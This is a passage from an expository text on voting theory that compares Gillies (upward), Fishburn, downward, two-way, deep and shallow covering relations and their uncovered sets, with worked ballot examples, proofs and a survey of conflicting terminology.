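These would be enough even if the other three comparisons were all reversed. A candidate may have several minimal supports. One of a's consists of a's win over b and b's wins over c and d, but a also beats c directly. Contet and colleagues recommend using the shortest route to each rival, so they would show the direct win over c. They then turn each route into a line of plain text.

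The proofs can be much longer under other rules. If the rule elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins, a minimal support may have to rule out a higher total for each rival. With ten candidates, the smallest support can require 36 results, compared with nine for the uncovered set. But since every uncovered candidate needs the same number of results, the length of the proof cannot help to choose among them.

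The candidates who lost may be more interested in an explanation. In August 2026, Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, showed that the smallest proof that a candidate is covered also contains exactly m − 1 results. To prove that x covers y, we need:

1. the result that x beats y;
2. for each of the other m − 2 candidates z, either the result that x beats z or the result that z beats y.

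An exception is someone whom y beats and x does not. Each result in the second group rules out z as an exception, because either x beats z or z beats y.

In Example A, an official could prove to c that b covers it by saying, "You lost to b. Of the other two candidates, a also beat you, and b beat d." The proof holds whether or not c beat d, and however a fared against b and d.

Proving that a candidate is outside the Smith set can take more results than proving that the candidate is covered. We have to divide the m candidates into two groups, with this candidate in the second, and show that everyone in the first group beats everyone in the second. If the first group has t members, this takes t(m − t) results. With ten candidates, the smallest such proof can need 25 results, while nine are always enough to show that a candidate is covered.

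Contet and colleagues cite research on procedural justice, which finds that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they consider the process fair. They also cite evidence that publishing all the data behind a decision is not enough to create trust, and a study in which explaining election results increased acceptance, especially among people who disliked the outcome. They have not yet tested their own explanations on voters, and they assume that shorter proofs are simpler without evidence that readers agree. Because such a proof takes the rule as given, it can convince c that b covers c, but not that being covered is a good reason to exclude a candidate.

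These proofs are short because their writer already knows the comparison results. Without those results, finding the whole uncovered set can require a number of comparisons proportional to m², whereas testing for a Condorcet winner takes at most 2m − 3. In October 2026, Arora and Kumar proved in *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* that even a quantum algorithm needs a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to m^(3/2). The number of comparisons matters little when voters submit complete rankings, which already contain every comparison, but it can matter when each comparison requires a separate poll or experiment.

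## Gillies covering and upward covering are the same relation

"Gillies covering" and "upward covering" are two names for one version of covering, in which x covers y if x beats y and everyone who beats x also beats y. The uncovered set is therefore the same under both names, with or without ties.

### The two definitions side by side

Duggan defines Gillies covering in symbols. x covers y if

xPy and P(x) ⊆ P(y).

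Here xPy means that x beats y, and P(x) is the set of candidates who beat x. The sign ⊆ means that every member of the first set also belongs to the second.

Brandt and Fischer define upward covering with different letters. If D(x) stands for the set of candidates who beat x, then x covers y if

x ≻ y and D(x) ⊆ D(y).

The symbols match one for one:

| Meaning | Duggan | Brandt and Fischer |
|---|---|---|
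| x beats y | xPy | x ≻ y |
| The candidates who beat x | P(x) | D(x) |
| Everyone who beats x also beats y | P(x) ⊆ P(y) | D(x) ⊆ D(y) |

Swapping the symbols turns one definition into the other, so x covers y under one exactly when x covers y under the other. Both papers define the uncovered set as the candidates that no other candidate covers. They differ only in that Brandt and Fischer assume a finite list of alternatives, while Duggan also allows infinitely many, such as every possible tax rate. This difference does not matter in an election with a finite number of candidates.

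Berghammer and Schnoor state that Duggan's "Gilles" covering and Brandt and Fischer's upward covering are the same relation. They misspell the first name, which honours Donald Gillies and which Duggan spells correctly. Their formula also gives a way to find the relation, which is to start with all the arrows and delete the arrow from x to y if some candidate beats x but not y. Each remaining arrow points from a candidate to one that it covers.

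Duggan also treats the two names as equivalent, describing Brandt and Fischer's work in a footnote as based on Gillies covering and another version, Bordes covering. The same six-candidate example appears in both papers, with the same three candidates uncovered.

### Where the names come from

Gillies introduced the relation in 1959 in work on cooperative games, in which players form groups and divide what each group earns. The alternatives in these games are ways of dividing the earnings, and one division beats another if some group prefers it and can bring it about. The definition of covering depends only on which alternatives beat which, so voting theorists could apply it to majority comparisons.

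If we picture the candidates who beat x as standing above x, "upward" covering compares the candidates above x with those above y. According to Miller, Georges Bordes used a similar image in 1983 when he wrote of "upstream" dominance. Bordes labelled the resulting uncovered set Fu, and Jeffrey Banks and Bordes relabelled it UCu in 1988. Holliday and Pacuit say that x "left-covers" y if everyone who beats x also beats y, because in z → x the candidate who beats x is on the left. They get the Gillies version by also requiring that x beat y.

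The name "Gillies" was in use long before Duggan's 2011 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 2013. Bordes, Le Breton and Salles wrote of "Gillies' subrelation" in 1992. Brandt and Fischer's term "upward" dates from 2008.

The relation also appears without either name in papers on spatial voting, which represent policies as points and usually assume that voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal. Miller, following a 2006 article by Elizabeth Penn, lists four examples: Shepsle and Weingast (1984), Cox (1987), Epstein (1998), and Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004). All four define covering by the Gillies condition but cite Richard McKelvey, whose 1986 article also requires x to beat everyone whom y beats. Shepsle and Weingast published two years before McKelvey, so they must have been citing a draft. So a citation to McKelvey does not establish which definition a paper uses.

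### What changes if x need not beat y

A reader could take "upward" to mean only that we look at who beats each candidate. On that reading, x covers y whenever everyone who beats x also beats y, and x no longer has to beat y.

That condition is too weak to use alone. If one voter ranks abc and another ranks cba, every pair ties, so under this condition each candidate covers the other two and no candidate is uncovered. A formula for covering in *Matrix-vector representation of various solution concepts* omits the requirement that x beat y, so it returns an empty set for these two ballots.

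Peter Fishburn's 1977 version avoids the problem by requiring y to have at least one extra loss. Candidate x Fishburn-covers y if every candidate who beats x also beats y, and at least one candidate beats y but not x. In the all-tied election, no candidate has an extra loss, so all three are uncovered.

Example B (ballots abc, abc, cab and bca) shows how Fishburn covering differs from Gillies covering. Its majority relation is a → b → c, with a tie between a and c:

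| Candidate | Beaten by |
|---|---|
| a | nobody |
| b | a |
| c | b |

Under Gillies covering, a candidate can cover only someone whom they beat, so there are two arrows to check:

- a beats b, and nobody beats a, so a covers b.
- b beats c, but a beats b and only ties c, so b does not cover c.

Candidate a cannot cover c because they tie. The Gillies uncovered set is {a, c}.

Under Fishburn covering, the tie no longer prevents a from covering c. Nobody beats a, so no candidate beats a without also beating c, and b beats c but not a. Candidate a also covers b, because a beats b and nobody beats a. Nobody covers a, because a covered candidate must lose to someone, and a does not. The Fishburn uncovered set is therefore {a}.

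A fifth voter with the ballot abc would make a the Condorcet winner, while one with the ballot cab would create a cycle in which all three candidates are uncovered. Under Gillies covering, neither a nor c covers the other because they tie 2–2, whereas under Fishburn covering a covers c, based on a comparison of their losses to other candidates.

### Why Fishburn's set lies inside the Gillies set

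Suppose x covers y in the Gillies sense. Then everyone who beats x also beats y, which is the first part of Fishburn's condition. The second part, that someone beats y without beating x, holds because x beats y and does not beat itself. So x also covers y in Fishburn's sense.

It follows that Fishburn covering excludes every candidate that Gillies covering excludes, so Fishburn's set always lies inside the Gillies set. Duggan proves the same inclusion by contradiction.

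The two sets can differ only because of ties. If x Fishburn-covers y, then y cannot beat x, because y would then also have to beat itself. So x either beats or ties y, and if x beats y, x also covers y in the Gillies sense. A candidate in the Gillies set but not in Fishburn's must therefore tie every candidate who Fishburn-covers them.

When at least one candidate is undominated, Fishburn's set is exactly the core. An undominated candidate has no losses, so it Fishburn-covers every candidate with at least one loss. No candidate can cover an undominated one, because that would require having fewer than zero losses. The Gillies set also contains the whole core, but it can keep other candidates, such as c in Example B.

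The sets can also differ when the core is empty. *Matrix-vector representation* uses an example with six candidates and nine wins, in which the other six pairs tie:

| Candidate | Beaten by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 1, 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |

Candidate 4 beats 2, and the only candidate who beats 4 is 6, who also beats 2, so 4 covers 2 in the Gillies sense. This is the only Gillies covering, so the Gillies set is {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Fishburn covering also excludes 1. Candidates 1 and 5 tie, 4 beats both, and 3 beats 1 but not 5, so 5 covers 1 and the Fishburn set is {3, 4, 5, 6}.

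### Choosing between Fishburn and Gillies

Fishburn's set leaves fewer candidates for a tiebreaker to choose from. In Example B, a committee that drew lots from the Gillies set could elect c, even though three of the four voters prefer b to c and no majority prefers anyone to a. Anyone who thinks a committee should elect an undominated candidate whenever it can has good reason to use Fishburn's set.

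The main argument for Gillies covering is that a tie is not a defeat. In Example B, half the voters prefer c to a, so a has no advantage over c in a direct comparison. Duggan makes this precise with shortlists. A shortlist is stable if every candidate left off it loses to someone on it. The Gillies uncovered set contains every candidate who is on some stable shortlist and loses to no one else on it. In Example B, the shortlist {a, c} is stable because a beats b, and neither a nor c beats the other.

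Suppose x is uncovered, and put everyone who does not beat x on the shortlist, including x. Anyone left off beats x but does not cover x, and so loses to someone who does not beat x. That person is on the list, so the list is stable. Conversely, suppose x is on a stable shortlist and loses to nobody on it. Any y who beats x must be off the list, so someone on the list beats y. That person does not beat x, so y does not cover x.

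Duggan concedes that it may seem arbitrary to concentrate on relations that require x to beat y, but justifies the choice by noting that sets such as Fishburn's have no equally simple description in terms of stable shortlists. This argument rests on mathematical convenience and will not persuade someone who cares most about undominated candidates.

Holliday and Pacuit found more practical differences. One concerns clones, candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. Under a clone-independent rule, withdrawing one of the clones never changes whether the group has a winner. The Gillies version passes this test and Fishburn's fails it. These six ballots reproduce the failure they report:

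- bedf, bdfe and bfed;
- edfb, dfeb and fedb.

Three voters rank the clones d, e and f all above b, and three rank them all below b, so b ties each of them 3–3. Among the clones, e beats d, d beats f and f beats e, each by 4–2. Only b is undominated, and Fishburn's set is {b}. If f withdraws, e is also undominated, and the set becomes {b, e}. f's entry therefore removes the clones from Fishburn's set. The Gillies set is {b, d, e, f} when f runs and {b, e} when f does not, so it includes at least one clone in both cases.

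A supporter of b could exploit this weakness of Fishburn's version by nominating f. A defender can reply that b is still the only candidate whom no majority would replace, and that the tactic depends on exact ties.

On the same ballots, the two versions also differ when smaller contests are combined. In a contest among only d, e and f, all three are uncovered because they form a cycle. In a contest between only b and e, both are uncovered because they tie. Yet Fishburn's version excludes e when all four candidates run. Under Gillies covering, a candidate who is uncovered in both smaller contests is also uncovered in the combined one, a property Holliday and Pacuit call amalgamation. It holds because y fails to cover e only if y does not beat e or someone beats y without beating e, and adding candidates cannot change either fact.

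Fishburn's version does have a weaker form of this protection. If a would win without b in the race, and a beats b, then a still wins when b enters. This also holds under the Gillies version.

Brandt and Fischer set aside Fishburn's version and a similar one by Miller because, they say, such relations have undesirable properties when pairs tie. They do not name the properties but refer readers to Dutta and Laslier's *Comparison functions and choice correspondences* (1999), which extends the uncovered set from tournaments to any numerical comparison in which x's score against y is the negative of y's score against x. Majority margins are one such comparison. Brandt and Fischer also say that Fishburn defined the relation only for tournaments, but Holliday and Pacuit report that his definition covered elections with ties from the start.

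The clone example is the more serious objection to Fishburn's version, because under that version the result can depend on which similar candidates are listed. But for a committee facing a simple tie like the one in Example B, {a} is easier to defend than {a, c}.

### Other names for covering

"Miller covering" is the least reliable name, because authors have used it for several relations. In a 1980 article on tournaments, Miller defined x as covering y if x beats everyone y beats. For elections with ties, Miller meant to require that x do at least as well as y in both wins and losses, and strictly better in one of them. A typographical error in a footnote removed the "strictly better" requirement. Miller published a correction in 1983, but another typographical error deleted its set-inclusion symbols. An unpublished 1979 paper had required x to do strictly better in both wins and losses.

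Bordes, Le Breton and Salles then used "Miller's subrelation" for another condition, under which x beats both y and everyone y beats. This is downward covering, which Duggan calls Bordes covering.

The name "Fishburn set" can also mislead. One popular encyclopedia definition gives it, along with "Landau set", as another name for the uncovered set, but says that x covers y if x beats everyone y beats and at least one more candidate. In Example B, c beats nobody, so a and b both cover c. But a does not cover b, because b beats c and a only ties c. The uncovered set under this definition is therefore {a, b}, whereas Fishburn's own condition gives {a}.

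The *Uncovered set* page on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, states the two-step rule for tournaments in terms of "beatpaths", or chains of wins. The rule needs to be changed before it is applied to cases where pairs tie.

The table gives the condition behind each name.

| Name | When x covers y | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies covering, Gillies' subrelation | x beats y, and everyone who beats x also beats y | Duggan; Bordes, Le Breton and Salles |
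| Upward covering | The same | Brandt and Fischer |
| Covering, with a citation to McKelvey | Often the same | Cox; Epstein; Bianco and colleagues |
| McKelvey covering, two-way covering | x beats y, everyone who beats x also beats y, and x beats everyone whom y beats | McKelvey; Duggan |
| Fishburn covering | Everyone who beats x also beats y, and someone beats y but not x | Fishburn; Holliday and Pacuit |
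| Miller's covering of 1980 | x beats everyone whom y beats | Miller, for tournaments; Duggan, as "Miller shading" |
| Miller's corrected covering of 1983 | x does at least as well as y in both wins and losses, and strictly better in one | Miller |
| Miller's subrelation, downward covering | x beats y and everyone whom y beats | Bordes, Le Breton and Salles; Brandt and Fischer |
| Landau set, or "Fishburn set" | x beats everyone whom y beats, and at least one candidate more | A popular encyclopedia definition |

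Even research papers mix up who defined which covering relation. *Matrix-vector representation* first attributes the Gillies condition to Fishburn and Miller, but later notes that neither explicitly required x to beat y.

Three questions are enough to identify an author's definition, whatever its name:

1. **Must x beat y?** For Gillies covering the answer is yes. If x may also tie y, the definition belongs with Fishburn's or one of Miller's.
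2. **Which sets does the author compare?** Gillies covering compares the candidates who beat x with those who beat y. Other definitions compare the candidates whom x and y beat, or make both comparisons.
3. **Do ties count in the comparison?** In Gillies covering they do not. Duggan's Bordes covering looks similar, because it requires everyone who beats or ties x to beat or tie y. But the candidates who beat or tie x are simply those whom x does not beat. The condition therefore means that x beats everyone whom y beats, which makes it downward covering.

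## Choosing between upward, downward and two-way covering

When some pairs tie, a candidate can have fewer defeats than a rival without having more victories. Upward covering compares only the defeats. Two other versions take victories into account:

- in downward covering, x covers y if x beats y and everyone whom y beats;
- in two-way covering, x covers y if x covers y both upward and downward.

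According to Duggan, Bordes published both the downward and two-way versions in 1983. Duggan names the downward version after Bordes but calls the two-way version McKelvey covering, because McKelvey was the first to develop it at length.

Each version of covering has its own uncovered set. *The Complexity of Computing Minimal Unidirectional Covering Sets* (2009) points out that the upward and downward sets are never empty, because both relations are transitive. Two-way covering combines these two relations, so it is also transitive and its uncovered set is never empty either. For all three versions, the search from the tournament case, which moves from each covered candidate to one who covers it, still ends at an uncovered candidate.

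### One tie and three different results

Example B (ballots abc, abc, cab and bca) has two wins and one tie:

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | nobody | c |
| b | c | a | nobody |
| c | nobody | b | a |

Only the two wins need checking:

| Win | Upward covering? | Downward covering? |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | Yes, nobody beats a | No, b beats c and a only ties c |
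| b beats c | No, a beats b and only ties c | Yes, c beats nobody |

The upward set is {a, c} and the downward set is {a, b}. Neither win passes both tests, so the two-way set is {a, b, c}. The upward and downward sets have two members each, which cannot happen when no pair ties.

Candidate c lost only to b, but it survives upward covering because it tied a, who beat b. Candidate b lost only to a, but it survives downward covering because it beat c, whom a only tied.

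Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* that an undominated candidate upward covers everyone it beats, because it has no defeats to compare. When the core is not empty, the upward set therefore contains only core members and candidates who tie with every core member. Under downward covering, a candidate with no victories survives only if nobody beats it, since anyone who beats it also covers it.

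Upward and downward covering swap when ballots are reversed. If every voter reversed their ballot, every majority win would become a loss, and x would cover y upward on the original ballots exactly when y covers x downward on the reversed ones.

With three candidates, there are only seven patterns of wins and ties, counting relabelled patterns as the same. The three versions give different winners only in the pattern of Example B. If a beats b and c ties both, for example, the winners are {a, c} under all three versions.

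### How ties change the two-step rule

In a tournament, an uncovered candidate either beats each rival or beats some other candidate who beats that rival. When pairs can tie, ties may replace some of these wins, and the versions of covering differ in which ones.

To derive the upward rule, consider how y can fail to cover x. Either y does not beat x, or some candidate z beats y without beating x. In the first case, x beats or ties y. In the second, x beats or ties z, and z beats y. So x is in the upward uncovered set exactly when, for every other candidate y,

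- x beats or ties y; or
- x beats or ties some z who beats y.

For downward covering, y fails to cover x if y does not beat x, or if x beats some z whom y does not beat. A candidate whom y does not beat either beats or ties y. So x is in the downward uncovered set exactly when, for every other y,

- x beats or ties y; or
- x beats some z who beats or ties y.

For the upward set, the second step of a two-step route must be a win, and for the downward set, the first step must be a win. Either kind of route is enough for the two-way set, so at least one step must be a win.

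In Example B, c loses to b but reaches b through a, because c ties a and a beats b. This route counts for the upward set but not the downward one. Candidate b loses to a but reaches a through c, because b beats c and c ties a. This route counts for the downward set but not the upward one. Both routes count for the two-way set.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) describes the same difference by deleting arrows from loops of three candidates, where some links may be ties. A candidate is uncovered if no arrow into it remains. Example B has one such loop, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c ties a. Upward covering deletes b's win over c, downward covering deletes a's win over b, and two-way covering deletes both.

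Two-way covering excludes a candidate only if a single rival covers it in both directions. It is not enough for one rival to cover it upward and another downward. Suppose that five candidates have these results, and all other pairs tie:

- a beats c;
- b beats c and d;
- c beats d;
- e beats b.

Candidate a covers c upward because nobody beats a, but not downward, because c beats d but a only ties d. Candidate b covers c downward because b also beats d, but not upward, because e beats b but only ties c. So c is outside both the upward and the downward sets, yet it belongs to the two-way set. Combining the upward and downward lists to get the two-way set would wrongly leave c out.

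### Six candidates and no winner in common

The upward and downward sets can have no members in common. The example that Brandt and Fischer share with Duggan has six candidates, nine wins and six ties:

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | f | c, d, e |
| b | c, d | a, f | e |
| c | d | b | a, e, f |
| d | e, f | b, c | a |
| e | f | d | a, b, c |
| f | a, b | d, e | c |

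Candidate a covers b upward, because only f beats a, and f also beats b. Likewise, c covers d and e covers f. None of the other six wins is a case of upward covering, so the upward uncovered set is {a, c, e}.

Candidate b covers c downward, because c beats only d, and b also beats d. Likewise, d covers e and f covers a. No other win passes the downward test, so the downward set is {b, d, f}. No win passes both the upward and downward tests, so the two-way set contains all six.

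The candidates in the upward set have one victory and one defeat each, while those in the downward set have two of each. All six have as many victories as defeats, so the choice depends on whether avoiding a defeat matters more than gaining a victory. A committee could not avoid the choice by requiring its winner to be in both sets, because no candidate in this example is in both.

McGarvey's recipe produces this pattern with eighteen ballots, two for each win. It could therefore occur in a real vote.

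In other elections, one uncovered set lies strictly inside the other, but neither version of covering always gives the smaller set. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If a fourth candidate, d, beats a and ties the others, upward covering excludes a, while downward covering excludes nobody. If d instead loses to a and ties the others, downward covering excludes d, while upward covering excludes nobody.

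### Deep and shallow covering

Duggan introduced two further versions that act as bounds on the others:

- x covers y deeply if everyone who beats or ties x also beats y;
- x covers y shallowly if x beats or ties y, and everyone who beats x beats or ties y.

Duggan counts each candidate as tying itself, so x can cover y deeply only if x beats y. Deep covering is the hardest relation to satisfy and excludes the fewest candidates. Shallow covering is the easiest and excludes the most. Writing ∩ for the candidates in both of two sets and ∪ for those in at least one, the uncovered sets satisfy

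shallow ⊆ upward ∩ downward ⊆ upward ∪ downward ⊆ two-way ⊆ deep.

To prove this, we show that each kind of covering implies the next. Any candidate uncovered under one kind is therefore also uncovered under the kinds before it, so the uncovered sets are nested in the opposite order.

1. Deep covering implies two-way covering. Suppose that everyone who beats or ties x also beats y. Then x beats y, and everyone who beats x beats y, so x covers y upward. Now take any z whom y beats. If x did not beat z, then z would beat or tie x, and would therefore beat y, which is impossible. So x beats z, and x covers y downward too.
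2. Two-way covering implies both upward and downward covering, by definition.
3. Upward covering implies shallow covering, because anyone who beats y also "beats or ties" y.
4. Downward covering implies shallow covering. Suppose that x beats y and everyone whom y beats, and take any z who beats x. If y beat z, then x would beat z as well, which is impossible. So z beats or ties y.

The table compares the five two-step rules and their results in Example B.

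| Version | x must reach y directly by | Or through some z by | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | a win | two wins | {a} |
| Upward | a win or tie | a win or tie, then a win | {a, c} |
| Downward | a win or tie | a win, then a win or tie | {a, b} |
| Two-way | a win or tie | two steps, at least one a win | {a, b, c} |
| Deep | a win or tie | any two wins or ties | {a, b, c} |

#### What the bounds mean

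Suppose a separate coin toss settles each tied pair. The result is a tournament, in which all the usual versions of covering agree. The deep set contains every candidate who is uncovered after at least one combination of tosses, and the shallow set contains every candidate who is uncovered after every combination.

Suppose x is in the deep set, and let x win all its own tosses. If some y still beats x, then y beat x from the start. Since x is in the deep set, there is a z such that x beats or ties z, and z beats or ties y. After the tosses x beats z, and if z and y are tied, we let z win. These choices never conflict, because each y beat x originally and no z did. Conversely, any route of wins after the tosses was a route of wins or ties before them.

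For the shallow set, no toss can remove a route made only of wins. If x has no such route to y, then when x loses all its tosses and y wins all of its own, x still has no route to y, so y covers x.

#### Why neither bound makes a good winning condition

The shallow set can be empty, as it is when four voters cast the ballots abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by 3–1, while a ties c and b ties d. Only d beats a, and d ties b, so a covers b shallowly. By the same reasoning, b covers c, c covers d and d covers a, so every candidate is covered.

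If a wins the coin toss against c and b wins the toss against d, the result is the tournament in Example A, where c is the only covered candidate. The other three combinations each exclude a different one of a, b and d, so no candidate is uncovered after all four. The upward, downward, two-way and deep sets each contain all four candidates.

The shallow set is empty even when there are only two candidates and they tie, because each shallowly covers the other. Both are undominated, and an empty set doesn't help a committee that has to elect one of them.

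The deep set has the opposite problem. Duggan gives an example with four voters, two of whom rank abc and two cab. Everyone prefers a to b, while c ties both. Two-way covering excludes b because no alternative beats a, and b doesn't beat any. But b belongs to the deep set because it ties c, which also ties a.

This is also an argument against settling tied pairs by coin toss before finding the uncovered candidates. If b won the toss against c, and c won against a, the three candidates would form a cycle and b could be elected, even though every voter prefers a to b.

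#### Shortlists

Duggan's shortlist argument for upward covering extends to the other versions. On a stable shortlist, everyone left off loses to someone on the list. We can relax this so that a tie is enough. We can also vary what a winner must do against the others on the list, which gives four sets:

| Everyone left off the list... | Winner loses to nobody on the list | Winner beats everyone else on the list |
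|---|---|---|
| loses to someone on it | Upward | Shallow |
| loses to or ties someone on it | Deep | Downward |

In Example B, b is in the downward set because of the shortlist {b, c}. Candidate b beats c, and a, the only candidate left off, ties c. Candidate c has no such shortlist. Since c beats nobody, the list could contain only c. That would leave off b, who beats c and so doesn't lose to or tie anyone on the list.

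To prove the downward case, suppose that x is downward uncovered, and let the list contain x and everyone x beats. Anyone not on the list beats or ties x. Those who tie x meet the relaxed condition because x is on the list. If y beats x, then x must beat some z that y does not beat, since otherwise y would cover x. This z is on the list and beats or ties y, so y also meets the condition.

Conversely, suppose that x beats everyone else on such a list. Any y who beats x is not on the list, and someone on it, z, beats or ties y. Since y beats x, z is not x, which means that x beats z and y does not. So y does not cover x.

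Two-way covering has no equally simple description. Duggan gives one, but it uses two lists at once and compares pairs of candidates.

### Finding out whether the choice matters

Often the choice of definition makes no difference to the winners. The following procedure checks this:

1. Look for a Condorcet winner. If there is one, that candidate covers everyone else under every version, and the procedure ends.
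2. Find the Smith set and discard everyone outside it.
3. Check whether any two of the remaining candidates tie. If none do, all the versions agree, and the usual tournament test is enough.
4. Otherwise, compute the upward, downward and two-way sets.
5. Report whether the three sets are the same. If they differ, list the candidates who are in all three and those whose place depends on the definition.

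Step 2 is safe because every member of the Smith set beats every outsider. Since all members have the same results against outsiders, outsiders don't affect whether one member covers another. Each member also covers every outsider both ways and deeply, because only other members can beat or tie it, and they beat every outsider too. Ties between outsiders therefore never matter.

For step 4, a spreadsheet can apply the two-step rules. Let W be the matrix of wins from the tournament case. Let N have a 1 in row x and column y if x beats or ties y, and a 0 otherwise, with ones on the diagonal because each candidate ties itself. Multiplying N by W counts the two-step routes that begin with a win or tie and end with a win. Multiplying in the other order counts those that begin with a win and end with a win or tie. The tests are:

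- upward: x is uncovered if row x of N + NW contains no zero;
- downward: x is uncovered if row x of N + WN contains no zero;
- two-way: x is uncovered if row x of N + NW + WN contains no zero.

For Example B, with the columns in the order a, b, c, the calculation is:

| Row | N | NW | WN | N + NW | N + WN | N + NW + WN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 2 2 | 1 2 2 | 1 3 3 |
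| b | 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 2 | 1 1 2 | 1 1 3 |
| c | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

The zero in row b of N + NW means a covers b upward. The zero in row c of N + WN means b covers c downward. The last column has no zeros, so nobody covers anyone both ways.

The report for Example B would state that a is uncovered under all three definitions, b only under the downward and two-way definitions, and c only under the upward and two-way definitions. It would attribute the difference to the 2–2 tie between a and c.

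### What speaks for each version

Upward covering suits a decision that opponents may try to reverse, because it compares candidates by their defeats, and each defeat means that a majority would prefer someone else. It excludes y when some x beats y and every candidate who beats x also beats y. In Example B it excludes b, because three of the four voters prefer a to b and no majority prefers anyone else to a. However, it can keep a candidate who beats no one, such as c, who loses to b by 3–1.

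Downward covering suits a contest in which candidates must show they can defeat others. It excludes any candidate who loses to someone and beats nobody, such as c in Example B. But it keeps b in that example, even though a beats b and is the only undominated candidate. A committee using it would have to explain to three of its four members why b was still eligible when they all preferred a to b.

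Two-way covering excludes a candidate y only when some candidate x covers it both ways, meaning that x beats every candidate that y beats, and y loses to every candidate that beats x. This makes each exclusion easier to defend but leaves more candidates for the tiebreaker to choose among. In Example B, two-way covering excludes nobody.

A more theoretical argument for two-way covering comes from electoral competition. Suppose two parties each nominate one candidate, without knowing the other's choice, and the majority comparison between the nominees decides the election. When there is no undominated candidate, a predictable party can always be beaten, so the parties may choose at random. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, then in an equilibrium neither party can improve its expected result by changing its plan.

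In the six-candidate example, every candidate has as many victories as defeats. If one party picks one of the six at random with equal probability, the other party's expected result is zero whomever it nominates. Both parties can therefore choose this way in equilibrium, and any of the six may be nominated. The two-way set contains all six, but the upward and downward sets each leave out three.

Dutta and Laslier proved that, with finitely many candidates, the two-way set always contains every candidate a party might nominate in equilibrium. Duggan constructed a ten-candidate election in which the upward set contains none of these candidates, and another in which the downward set contains none. McKelvey's 1986 article, *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-free Properties of Social Choice*, shows that when policies have several dimensions, the uncovered set contains the equilibrium outcomes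 of three institutions, including two-candidate elections and cooperation in small committees.

This argument matters most for predicting what politicians will propose. A committee choosing a winner from its own ballots has less reason to care which candidates two imaginary parties would nominate. The prediction may also change if voters act strategically too. Duggan and Jackson found that parties may then choose platforms outside the two-way set, though still inside the deep set.

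Researchers most often treat two-way covering as the standard. Miller calls it the most authoritative definition because researchers on spatial voting normally cite McKelvey, but he lists several authors who use downward covering, including Banks in 1985 and Laslier and Picard in 2002. Brandt, Chen and colleagues use two-way covering by default in their study of assigning houses to people. The majority comparisons there are between whole assignments, and anyone who gets the same house in both is indifferent, so two assignments can tie even when everyone ranks the houses strictly.

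Two-way covering is the safest choice for a committee that wants one rule for excluding candidates, because members don't have to decide whether victories or defeats matter more. If they also want to elect an undominated candidate whenever there is one, they should adopt that as a separate rule, because none of the three versions guarantees it. Even the upward set in Example B contains c.

Whichever version the committee prefers, it should write the full condition into its rules before anyone votes. Otherwise, after seeing the results of Example B, the chair could choose a definition that makes b eligible and c ineligible, or one that does the reverse.

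## What each version guarantees

Upward, downward and two-way covering give the same winners when no pair of candidates ties, and they share most of their guarantees even when some pairs tie. Three-candidate elections are enough to show where they differ.

### Condorcet winners and undominated candidates

All three versions select a single winner exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and they select that candidate. A Condorcet winner covers every rival both ways, so no one else is uncovered. Conversely, every covered candidate is covered by some uncovered candidate, so if x is the only uncovered candidate, x covers, and therefore beats, all the others. Fishburn covering lacks this property. In Example B (ballots abc, abc, cab and bca), it selects a alone, although a only ties c.

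A candidate y who loses to every other candidate never wins. Any other candidate x covers y in both senses, because x beats y, everyone who beats x also beats y, and y beats nobody.

All three versions keep every undominated candidate, because one candidate must beat another to cover it. In an example from Duggan, y beats z, and x ties both. Nobody beats x, but y has one more win than x. Without this requirement, a rule could let y eliminate x because of that extra win, even though no majority wants to replace x.

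### The Smith set and the Schwartz set

Every member of the Smith set covers every outsider both ways, so all three uncovered sets lie inside it. They can be smaller. Shvydun (2015), in *Normative Properties of Multi-Criteria Choice Procedures and Their Superpositions*, illustrates a range of choice rules with eight rankings, which we can read as ballots:

- 2 voters rank abcd;
- 1 voter ranks acdb;
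- 2 voters rank bcad;
- 1 voter ranks dcba;
- 2 voters rank dbca.

Here b beats a and c, c beats a and d, a beats d, and b ties d. The Smith set contains all four candidates, but the upward set is {b, d}, the downward set is {b, c} and the two-way set is {b, c, d}. Candidate a is missing from all three because c covers a both ways. The only candidate that beats c is b, which also beats a, and the only candidate that a beats is d, which c also beats.

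The Schwartz set is a stricter test for elections with ties. It combines the minimal non-empty groups of candidates who lose to nobody outside their group. In this election it contains only b, so each of the three versions keeps someone outside it, but every version always keeps at least one member of the Schwartz set. If a member x is not a winner, some uncovered y covers x and so beats x. Nobody outside x's group beats x, so y is also in that group and therefore in the Schwartz set.

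### Candidates whom everyone ranks below another

All three versions exclude Pareto-dominated candidates. Suppose that every voter prefers x to y, and let z be any third candidate. Anyone who prefers z to x also prefers z to y, and anyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z. Writing n(zx) for the number of voters who rank z above x, we get

n(zy) ≥ n(zx) and n(yz) ≤ n(xz).

So z's margin over y is at least as large as z's margin over x. If z beats x, then z beats y. If y beats z, both margins are negative, so x beats z. Since x also beats y, x covers y in both the upward and downward senses. This removes y from the two-way set and from the upward and downward sets, which are subsets of it.

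Two-way covering also has a converse, which Felix Brandt, Christian Geist and Paul Harrenstein published in 2016. If x covers y both ways, then we can find ballots with the same wins and ties on which every voter prefers x to y. McGarvey's recipe for building ballots from arrows proves this, once we require every ballot to rank x above y. For each arrow we add two voters:

| Arrow | First ballot | Second ballot |
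|---|---|---|
| x → y | x y … | … x y |
| v → x | v x y … | … v x y |
| y → v | x y v … | … x y v |
| x → v | x v y … | … x y v |
| v → y | x v y … | … v x y |
| u → v | u v x y … | … x y u v |

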